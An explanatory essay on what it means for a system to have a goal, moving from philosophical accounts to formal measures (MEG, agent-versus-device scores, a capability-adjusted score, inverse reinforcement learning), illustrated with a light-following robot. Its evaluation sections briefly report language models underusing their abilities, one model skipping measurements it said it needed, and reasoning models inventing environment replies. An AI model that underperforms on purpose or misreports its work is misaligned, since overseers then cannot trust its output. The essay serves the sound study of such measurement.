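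Marbles have no such history, and neither do individually designed missiles or lamp robots. Both machines would have a purpose on an account that also included the designer's choices. But Tugby points out that this only explains the machine's goal by appealing to another purpose, the designer's intention.

A behaviour can also track one thing but have been selected for another. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright says experiments with artificial light show that the plankton's goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but he takes the function of this behaviour to be a steady oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton respond to light, but selection favoured the behaviour for a benefit that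 normally comes with keeping the light constant. Similarly, the lamp robot follows brightness, although the useful result is charging.

If purpose comes from a history of selection, an agent without that history has no purpose. *For a science of layered mechanisms* notes that an effect starts as an accident and becomes a function only after it has helped to preserve its own cause. So a copy of an evolved robot that formed by chance would behave exactly like the original but have no function. Okasha adds that choosing "the" function from a chain of useful effects is partly a matter of convention.

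Barandiaran and Rama instead look at how living systems maintain themselves now. The heart's function is to pump blood because organs such as the liver and lungs depend on it to do so, and it depends on them. Barandiaran and Rama apply the same reasoning to behaviour, where an animal's habits form a network and support one another. The highest goal is to keep this network going, and narrower goals such as finding a drink contribute to it.

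They deny that having an attractor is enough for having a goal. If it were, whatever state a system ended up in would be its goal, so no system could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore give special weight to what an agent does after an action ends. After succeeding, it should move on to something that fits its other goals. After failing, it should adjust, try another means or give up in a way that affects what it does next. A robot that just halts after a task may be indifferent to whether it succeeded. The lamp robot halts at the brightest cell whether or not the charger is there, so on this account it has no goal of its own.

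The missile has no goal either, even though it corrects its course much as a falcon does. Nothing in the missile depends on the hit, which destroys it. But some animals also destroy themselves by what they do, such as Pacific salmon, which swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. Barandiaran and Rama are concerned with maintaining habits rather than the body, but the salmon's journey ends both, so it is hard to explain as self-maintenance.

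Bedau's own solution to the equilibrium problem is to require that a goal-directed system's behaviour have value for someone or something. He imagines an animal with a marble in a bowl-shaped organ that helps it keep its balance. The marble moves like any other marble, but it is part of a goal-directed system because the animal benefits. On this account, the kidney is goal-directed because it benefits the animal, and so is the missile if it benefits the people who fire it. The lamp robot is also goal-directed while the lamp hangs above the charger.

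If someone moves the lamp, the robot walks to it as reliably as before but runs out of power. Nobody benefits, so on the value account the robot's behaviour seems to have lost its goal, although the robot has not changed. A moth that flies into a flame is similar. Bedau claims only that value is at least part of what the marble lacks, so the moth and the robot may still be directed at the light in a purely behavioural sense.

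### Goals as useful predictions

An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance towards a system works out what a rational agent in its place ought to believe and want, and predicts that the system will act accordingly. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the system's physical make-up and natural laws, and the design stance, which predicts it from the system's design on the assumption that the system works properly. Attributing a goal is justified if it gives good predictions that an observer using the other stances would miss, or could reach only with far more effort. According to Okasha, Dennett sees no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them.

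Gravity and the shape of the bowl are enough to predict the marble, and the design stance works well for the kidney. A pilot who knows nothing about a missile's electronics can still predict its turns by assuming that it wants to hit the aircraft. Knowing how the sensor works helps more when the pilot wants to distract the missile with a flare. An onlooker could predict the lamp robot's journeys by assuming that it wants to reach the light. But anyone who knows the robot's rule can predict the same journeys, and also that a torch held to its left sensor will turn it around.

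The justification therefore depends on what the predictor knows. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which scan their surroundings and then make long detours to reach prey that they can no longer see. Experiments show that they choose each move by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they seem to plan the route. Someone who thought the spider had a plan would correctly predict many successful hunts but would misunderstand how it hunts. That person would predict wrongly in a laboratory arrangement where following the lines led away from the prey.

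The intentional stance suits emergent goals because it does not require a system to represent its goal. But it cannot distinguish an emergent goal from a represented one if the agents behave alike, as the lamp and map robots do while the lamp and charger stay at cell 9. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) includes this limit in its mathematics. It models a system as a "transducer", which describes the system's external behaviour but not its internal state. It then couples this transducer to another that represents the environment and has a condition for success.

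### The four cases compared

Some of these verdicts apply a position to a case that its defenders did not discuss:

| Position | Marble | Kidney system | Missile | Lamp robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represented ends (Castelfranchi) | Neither goal nor function | Function | Goal of having the heat source straight ahead | Function of reaching the charger |
| Plasticity and persistence | Goal, unless a further condition excludes it | Goal | Goal | Goal of reaching the brightest cell |
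| Past selection | No function | Function | None, unless design counts | None, unless design counts |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Rama) | No goal | Function within the body | No goal | No goal |
| Value (Bedau) | No goal, unless something benefits | Goal | Goal, if its users benefit | Goal while the lamp marks the charger |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Attribution adds nothing | Attribution adds little | Useful to a pilot | Useful to someone who does not know the rule |

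The disagreement about the kidney is mostly about words, since people who speak of its goal and people who speak of its function can agree about how it works. The disagreement about the lamp robot is more practical, because on some views its goal is the brightness it follows, and on others it is the charging that makes it useful. Someone who relies on the robot needs to know about both, whichever is properly called its goal.

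### Whether goal-directedness can be objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, argues against measuring goal-directedness objectively, partly by criticising a numerical measure by MacDermott and colleagues. On this measure, behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that an observer can predict it well by assuming the agent is doing its best to reach that goal. In the standard example, a mouse looking for cheese in a grid scores high if it always takes the best route and low if it wanders at random.

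Rajcic and Søgaard start with cases where the measure fails. If the grid contains no cheese, no route is better than another, so searching looks the same as wandering. The measure also fails if a stone replaces the mouse, because a stone cannot move. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every route ends in it, so random movement is again as good as any other. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed toward an outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour then scores zero, which does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They also say that whether the mouse "affects" its fall into the black hole depends on how the observer models its choices.

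These cases show that a goal cannot be detected in some environments, which is a reason to test the mouse in a different grid. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say such problems could easily be addressed. They discuss another proposal, to measure first what an agent can do and then how much it uses that ability for a given task. This could distinguish a mouse that cannot reach the cheese from one that does not try.

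A deeper objection is that the same behavior may fit goals described in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, either now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell whether a system is directed at a goal or at the same goal with one more detail. Experiments can settle particular cases, but each one rules out only the alternatives that somebody thought of. For the lamp robot, moving the lamp distinguishes the goal "at the brightest cell" from "at the charger".

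Other agents make measurement still harder. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice smell the same cheese, observe each other's choices and move at the same time. Each choice depends on the other, so the model contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. The observer can use game theory, but must then assume that the mice cooperate or compete, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They accept that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent, because the model may be inadequate.

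They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, since different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies in the environment. To test whether goals show up inside a system, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (its internal numbers) which task it had learned. Both simple and more complex classifiers did no better than chance.

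This is weak evidence that goals have no internal trace. The networks sorted data points and did not pursue anything over time. The classifiers read the networks' weights, whereas the method that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise examined activations, the values inside a network while it runs. They concede that the fault may lie with the classifiers. A network's weights determine what it does, so running each network on data from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned. If so, the weights contained the difference and these classifiers failed to detect it.

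Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They want researchers to state their assumptions and to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations, but they do not consider such measures misguided.

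A measurement can depend on a description without being arbitrary. A train may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and be stationary relative to its seated passengers. Its speed depends on the reference point, but once that is chosen, the speed is a matter of fact.

The lamp robot works the same way. Suppose the charger stays at cell 9 while a tester tries every combination of nine starting cells and nine lamp positions. The robot ends at the brightest cell in all 81 trials but at the charger in only nine, when the lamp is also at cell 9. A robot that never moves would also end at the charger in nine trials, the ones that start at cell 9. If the charger always moved with the lamp, the lamp robot would reach it in all 81 trials. The result depends on the condition and the range of trials, but two testers who agree on both will get the same count. The robot would behave this way even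 if nobody were interested in it, so this dependence avoids Bedau's objections to goals that exist only through human interest.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little without the framework behind it, because a tester who chose the description after seeing the results could make almost any behaviour look purposeful. The tester can prevent this by naming the condition and the range of disturbances in advance, but doing so is much harder when an agent has many possible goals or when agents respond to one another.

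### What each position asks a tester to find

A tester who has named a condition in advance still needs different evidence depending on what they mean by a goal:

- For a represented end, the tester has to look inside the agent for a state that stands for the condition and that the agent compares with the world before acting. An expectation that merely accompanies the action is not enough.
- For plasticity and persistence, the tester varies the starting point, blocks routes and displaces the agent. To exclude marbles, the tester also checks whether the agent measures its error and uses energy from a separate source to correct it.
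- A claim about past selection requires records of which effects helped earlier versions to survive. For an evolved robot, these include the scoring rule and the trials.
- To find self-maintenance, the tester watches what the agent does after success and failure, and works out whether the agent's own organisation depends on the result.
- Bedau's account requires a beneficiary. For the lamp robot, the tester would check whether the battery actually charges, not just where the robot stops.
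- Under the intentional stance, the tester writes down predictions based on the supposed goal and compares them with predictions from the agent's physical make-up or design. New situations are the best test, because a list of past movements can reproduce familiar journeys just as well.

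## Testing for the goal from behaviour

A behavioural test compares what an agent does with what rival descriptions of the agent predict. It bears only on whether the agent meets a goal, not on whether it represents one. The test has five steps:

1. State the goal as a set of conditions that an observer can check.
2. Fix where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.
3. List rival descriptions of the agent, including some that involve no goal.
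4. Find a change to the surroundings for which the rivals predict different behaviour.
5. Make the change, record what the agent does, and score each description by how well it predicted the record.

### The procedure applied to the lamp robot

Suppose a tester suspects that the lamp robot's goal is to be at the charger. The tester can test this by checking whether the robot reaches the charger's cell within eight steps of its start and whether it is still there ten steps later. The second check rules out a robot that paces up and down the row and touches the charger on every lap.

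Next, the tester has to separate the agent from its surroundings. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) assumes "a clearly identified system" that receives inputs and returns outputs at regular time steps. The lamp robot's inputs are its three light readings, and its outputs are the commands to step left, step right or stay. The lamp, the charger and the floor are surroundings. If the tester counted the lamp as part of the agent, moving the lamp would change the agent, and the test would compare two different agents. The tester should record the commands as well as the positions, because on a row that slopes down toward cell 9, a robot might roll to the charger whatever its commands were.

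The robot's journeys to cell 9 fit several descriptions. Moving the lamp to cell 1 and leaving the charger at cell 9 separates some of them:

| Description | Lamp at 9, charger at 9, start at 4 | Lamp at 1, charger at 9, start at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the charger | Right | Right |
| Goes to the lamp | Right | Left |
| Goes to cell 9 | Right | Right |
| Always steps right | Right | Right |
| Walks at random | Either way | Either way |

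The tester scores each description by how probable it makes the recorded steps, counting only steps before arrival. The tester assumes that a robot pursuing a goal steps toward it with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1, and that a random walker steps each way with probability 0.5. The 0.1 allows for mistakes. If the pursuing robot were assumed to step toward its goal with probability 1, a single step away would rule that description out.

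With the lamp and charger both at cell 9, two runs from cell 4 give ten steps to the right. Their probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if the robot is pursuing something at cell 9, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if it is walking at random. The record therefore favours pursuit over chance by

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1.

But "charger" and "lamp" are exactly tied, because both predict every step equally well. More runs in the same room would not break the tie, even though after a hundred steps the evidence would favour pursuit over chance by more than 10²⁵ to 1.

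The tester now moves the lamp to cell 1 and starts the robot twice from cell 6. It takes ten steps to the left. "Lamp" gives these steps a probability of 0.9¹⁰ and "charger" gives them 0.1¹⁰, so the new record favours "lamp" by

(0.9 / 0.1)¹⁰ = 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion to 1.

"Cell 9" and "always steps right" lose by the same margin if they have the same error rate. In this room, "charger" even does worse than the random walk, by nearly ten million to 1.

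The figures depend on the assumed 0.9. With 0.7, pursuit beats chance by only 29 to 1 in the first room, and "lamp" beats "charger" by about 4,800 to 1 in the second, but the descriptions keep the same order. A tester who starts with a strong opinion should also multiply these ratios by their starting odds. With the original 0.9, someone who began at 99 to 1 against pursuit would be at about 3.6 to 1 in its favour after the first ten steps.

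The test with the lamp at cell 1 also rules out a clockwork car that always rolls five cells to the right, which would have matched both runs from cell 4.

The test shows only that "lamp" fits the behaviour better than the other descriptions the observer chose to list. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues, partly because of this dependence on the observer's choice, that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

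### The same approach with a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids drawn in text. They prompted the model to reach a goal square, one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid, so it did not need to explore or remember. The 300 random grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, with ten runs on each. The researchers compared the model's moves with the best possible ones.

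Some of their changes were meant to make no difference to an agent pursuing the goal square. They reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any score. A model with a habit of moving right would have done worse on some of the altered grids. The result is evidence against simple habits of this kind, though it doesn't prove that performance was identical.

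Another change tested whether the model treated a key as a means to the goal or simply went to keys. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, and the model had to collect a key first. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run, which fits either explanation. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

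In the other 83% of runs the model left the key alone, so it mostly treated the key as a means to an end. The 75% is also a share of a small number of moves, because only about 3% of the moves in these grids were non-optimal. But the model was still sometimes drawn to the key when it served no purpose. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

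In a further test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. With about a hundred runs of each kind, this four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The model also made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues point out that such failures may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. A tester who scores only success could not tell these two explanations apart.

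### Whether there is a goal: agent or device

The calculation for the lamp robot used a fixed error rate and a short list of descriptions. Orseau and colleagues use a more general version to estimate the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". A device description links inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts actions that serve it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

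P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the recorded actions, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. Each average can give some descriptions more weight than others.

The agents in this calculation choose a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over every value of ε from 0 to 1. If an agent with two options chooses the better one ten times out of ten, the calculation then gives those choices a probability of 1/11. For twenty times out of twenty, the probability is 1/21.

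In the lamp robot example, the result depends on which devices are considered. Suppose the candidate goals are the lamp and the charger, with equal weight. Suppose also that a device has separate reactions for when the right side is brighter and when the left side is brighter, each with its own unknown error rate. After the ten steps to the right, M_g and M_d are both 1/11, so the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.5.

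After the ten steps to the left, the device descriptions must fit two separate reactions, so M_d is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The lamp goal covers all twenty steps at once and gets 1/21. The charger goal gets almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/42, and the probability of an agent rises to about 0.74. But a tester who knows the robot could use a single device description, "step toward the brighter side". That description also gets 1/21, so the behaviour no longer favours an agent.

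Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat at this borderline too, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. By contrast, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much simpler to describe as wanting to win. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The network plays well even without searching ahead, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent in this sense.

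Their experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons. The devices reacted only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its previous move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different devices without random errors. The "device" and "agent" columns below give the negative natural logarithm of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better fit:

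| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Switches from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

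Having only two categories is a weakness in the random case, where the triangle gets a 92% probability of being a device although neither kind of description predicts its moves well. The result for switching balloons depends on the extra assumption that an agent may change its goal on the way. Without this assumption, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the formula favours the device description. The experimenters could also choose the triangle's moves themselves, so these results illustrate how the formula behaves but don't show how often it is right about systems whose goals are known.

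Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid listing candidate goals for the system under test. They compare two ways in which its policy could have come about. One draws a reward at random and takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it, and the other draws the policy itself at random. The score is the ratio

G = P(policy | drawn through a reward) / P(policy | drawn at random).

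The nine cells allow 19,683 possible tables of moves. Suppose the reward is always for reaching and staying on one cell, and all nine cells are equally likely. The best table for cell 9 then has a probability of 1/9 if someone picks a reward at random and uses the best table for it, but 1/19,683 if someone picks a table at random. Because the ratio is 2,187 to 1, a tester could say with confidence that the table serves some target, although the table robot does not store one.

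Larger worlds have too many policies to count this way, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate the ratio. They generated 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and used random policies for the rest. The most useful feature was how often a policy left the agent where it was, which the solved policies did less often. The nine-cell example fits this pattern, since a random table has "stay" on three cells on average and the table for reaching cell 9 has it on one. But this feature is only indirect evidence of a goal, and a classifier that relies on it could misjudge an agent whose goal is to stay still.

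### How strongly it pursues the goal: maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea of goals as useful predictions into a number by comparing predictions based on a goal with random guesses. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average utility that the agent could achieve, they consider the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from perfect pursuit through random choice to perfect avoidance. The score uses whichever of them best predicts the actual policy π:

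MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( ln π_maxent(D | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over what the agent does. The maximum is over the most random policies, π_maxent. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, because entropy is a measure of randomness.

For a single choice, the most-random policies have a simple form. They choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the expected utility of that option. With β at 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy chooses the better option more consistently. If the lamp robot gets +1 for stepping toward the light and −1 for stepping away, and it steps toward the light 90% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The score is

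0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37 nats.

The score is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. For a two-way choice, a robot that always steps toward the light scores the maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, and a random walker scores 0. An agent that is right 90% of the time scores only about half the maximum. At 80%, the example MacDermott and colleagues use, the score is 0.19.

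The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for pursuit over chance, so it grows with the number of decisions. Ten separate two-way choices can score up to 6.9 nats, or odds of 1,024 to 1. Scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

MEG gives avoiding an outcome the same score as seeking it. With the lamp at cell 1 and the charger at cell 9, the lamp robot always steps away from the charger, so it gets the full score for "charger" as well as for "lamp". MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance. Combining records from both rooms also helps. If half the choices come from each room, the robot steps toward the charger exactly half the time, so "charger" scores 0, while "lamp" still scores 0.69 per choice. But if the lamp and charger are always together, no amount of data can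 distinguish the two goals, because MEG only measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations on record.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further toward the cliff. The goal square is worth +10, the cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1.

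They first scored policies that made random moves with different frequencies. With ε at 0.1, the score for the actual reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 at 0.5 and was close to zero from 0.6 upward. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored the optimal policy each time. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score:

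| Number of goal squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the actual reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Average score for the utility functions found by search | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

As the task gets easier, the score for the actual reward mostly falls, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing that reward, but the score from the search stays high. When the goal region is larger, the agent still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its route better than the real reward does. A tester could easily mistake this narrower goal for the agent's goal.

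With one goal square, the search found an average score of only 34.3, although the actual reward scores 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that such a search can fail to find the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound.

Their measure also requires the tester to choose which variables the goal may concern. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because the agent can always be described as wanting to do exactly what it did. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative. If the tester leaves out the variable the agent is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

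They prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate condition, or subgoal, it scores at least as high for the subgoal as for the outcome, provided the tester allows any utility function over each. Suppose the lamp robot's steps affect its battery only by changing its position. The robot then scores at least as high for reaching certain positions as for charging, so a robot that wants a charged battery would appear to want to be at the charger for its own sake.

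To calculate MEG, the tester must also run different policies in the environment or in an accurate simulation of it. This is easy in a nine-cell environment but may be impractical for an agent that works on the open internet.

### How fully it uses its abilities: the capability-adjusted score

Two robots each step toward the light 70% of the time. One has a poor sensor that identifies the brighter side correctly in only 70% of readings, and it always follows the sensor. The other has a perfect sensor but often ignores it. Both score about 0.08 nats per choice on MEG, because they behave alike. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a score that separates such cases:

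GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For the robots, performance is the share of steps toward the light, and random performance is 0.5. The robot with the poor sensor could reach at most 0.7, so it scores (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 1. The robot with the perfect sensor could reach 1, so it scores (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A score above 1 would mean the tester had underestimated the agent's abilities.

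Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering*: build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
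- *Cognitive effort*: divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The model only has to state its answer.
- *Plan and execute*: do the same, but also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the model sometimes receives an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

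They estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks. For information gathering, the model measured one block and stated its height, which gave them a collection of its typical errors. A simulation then added errors from this collection to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the height of the resulting tower. Repeating this 10,000 times showed how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the main task as in the small one.

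With four blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Each model did every task and small task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially in information gathering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results on the tasks that involved measuring were near enough to 1 that the shortfall could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. It went ahead without doing so, and its towers were not the best possible.

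The score often differed from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in the combined task but still scored very high, because they built about as well as they did when building was the whole task.

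The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, in a separate test where a tower of blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This consistency is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. But all of these tests used blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing such a property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

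The researchers also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information-gathering results, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did well below what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. Longer conversations could also have reduced performance, so the researchers guided the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task alone, so length did not fully explain the shortfall.

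The score assumes that models make a fuller effort in small tasks than in large ones. If a model also measures carelessly when it has only one block to measure, the simulation underestimates its ability and its score comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Excluding these runs may have made those models look better than they were. The researchers could not test reasoning models systematically, because these models often invented the environment's replies.

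This score concerns only the task in the prompt, so unlike the agent-or-device probability and MEG with an unknown utility function, it cannot reveal a goal that the tester has not specified. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or to finish quickly, and either kind of training would discourage repeated measurements. A low score therefore cannot show whether a model is leaving its abilities unused or using them for something else.

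## What behaviour cannot settle

Even a complete record of what an agent does can leave its goal in doubt. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and an agent that stores a goal can act exactly like one that only follows rules. Real records are also incomplete, because a tester can try only some of the situations the agent may meet later.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent and tries to work out which reward function it is maximising. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy is optimal for it if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. It identifies degeneracy, the fact that many reward functions fit the same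 policy, as a key difficulty.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives a simple example, a reward of zero for everything. Every policy is optimal for it, because no policy can collect more than zero. An observer can also write a reward function that only one policy maximises. For any policy π, let

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise,

where s is the situation and a is the action. This function pays the agent for doing whatever it does. The lamp robot is optimal for a reward for following its own rule, and a stone is optimal for a reward for lying still. Knowing that some utility function fits an agent therefore tells an observer nothing about the agent.

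Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. They offer a solution for problems with entropy regularisation, where the agent's objective includes a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent's choices show how much more it values one option than another. The lamp robot, which always steps toward the light, shows only which step it prefers. The solution also requires the observer to know that the agent's objective includes the bonus.

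### Changing the surroundings or restricting the goals

Changing the surroundings rules out many rival goals, as when moving the lamp ruled out "at the charger". We can also cross the wires to the robot's motor so that the command "right" moves it left. With the lamp at cell 9, a robot on cell 5 commands "right", moves to cell 4, senses that its right side is still brighter, and keeps going until it is pushing against the wall at cell 1. A reward for being at the brightest cell no longer fits this behaviour, but a reward for commanding a step toward the brighter side still does.

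No experiment can rule out R_π, because the observer can write it to match any record of the agent's behaviour. But R_π cannot be used to predict that behaviour, since nobody can write it down without first knowing what the agent will do. A tester who names the candidate goals before the experiment can therefore ignore it.

A tester can also decide that some goals don't count. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* accepts goals such as human well-being but not "carry out this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A". Its author doesn't know of a theoretical way to draw this line.

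*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes one. A goal specifies which states the agent should reach in each environment, and the shortest program for computing the goal must be shorter than the shortest program for the agent's behaviour. This excludes a goal that simulates the agent and lists wherever it ends up, because such a goal would contain the agent's whole program. The proposal then scores each remaining goal on four points:

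- how simple the goal is;
- how often the agent reaches it across many environments, with a deduction if random movement would reach it easily;
- how quickly the agent reaches it compared with the best possible policy;
- how well a policy trained to pursue the goal predicts the agent's actions.

The deduction penalises empty goals. The lamp robot reaches the goal "on any cell" in every room, but so does a random walker, so this goal should score poorly.

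A reader objected that the formulas were arbitrary. The prediction score measures how much less the agent's action is worth than the best available action, as a fraction of the best action's value. If the best action is worth 10 and the agent picks one worth 9, the error is 10%. Adding 90 to every action's value leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the error becomes (100 − 99)/100, or 1%. The reader concluded that the scores are only proxies and would break down if someone optimised for them. The author agreed.

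The length limit has problems too. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a behaviour, so a tester can only estimate it. The lamp robot's rule is so short that a definition of "the brightest cell" may be just as long, in which case the limit would exclude the goal that best describes the robot. The limit also can't separate "the brightest cell" from "the darkest cell", which is equally simple. "The darkest cell" scores badly for the lamp robot only because the scoring is based on the assumption that an agent tends to reach its goals.

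### Preferences and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption that an agent is good at pursuing its goals in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They explain behaviour with a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the agent's environment works.

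Any reward function then fits any policy, because some planner links the two. These five pairs all fit the lamp robot:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| The brightness of the cell it moves to | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Minus that brightness | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| 1 for following its rule, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for following its rule, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
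| 0 for everything | Follows the rule whatever the reward |

In the second row, the robot prefers darkness but gets every decision backwards. It makes the same moves as a competent light-seeker in every room, so testing it in more rooms cannot distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with easier ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes nothing important, because the agent's preferences stay in the same order. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough environments. But when the agent may make systematic mistakes, more environments do not necessarily help.

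A robot that prefers the dark and always chooses wrongly is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. Suppose a robot stops as soon as it is within one cell of the lamp. It may be trying to get near the lamp, or it may be trying to reach the lamp and misjudging when it has arrived. Both explanations predict the same steps wherever the lamp is.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and argue that this does not help:

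1. Take the simplest pair that fits the agent.
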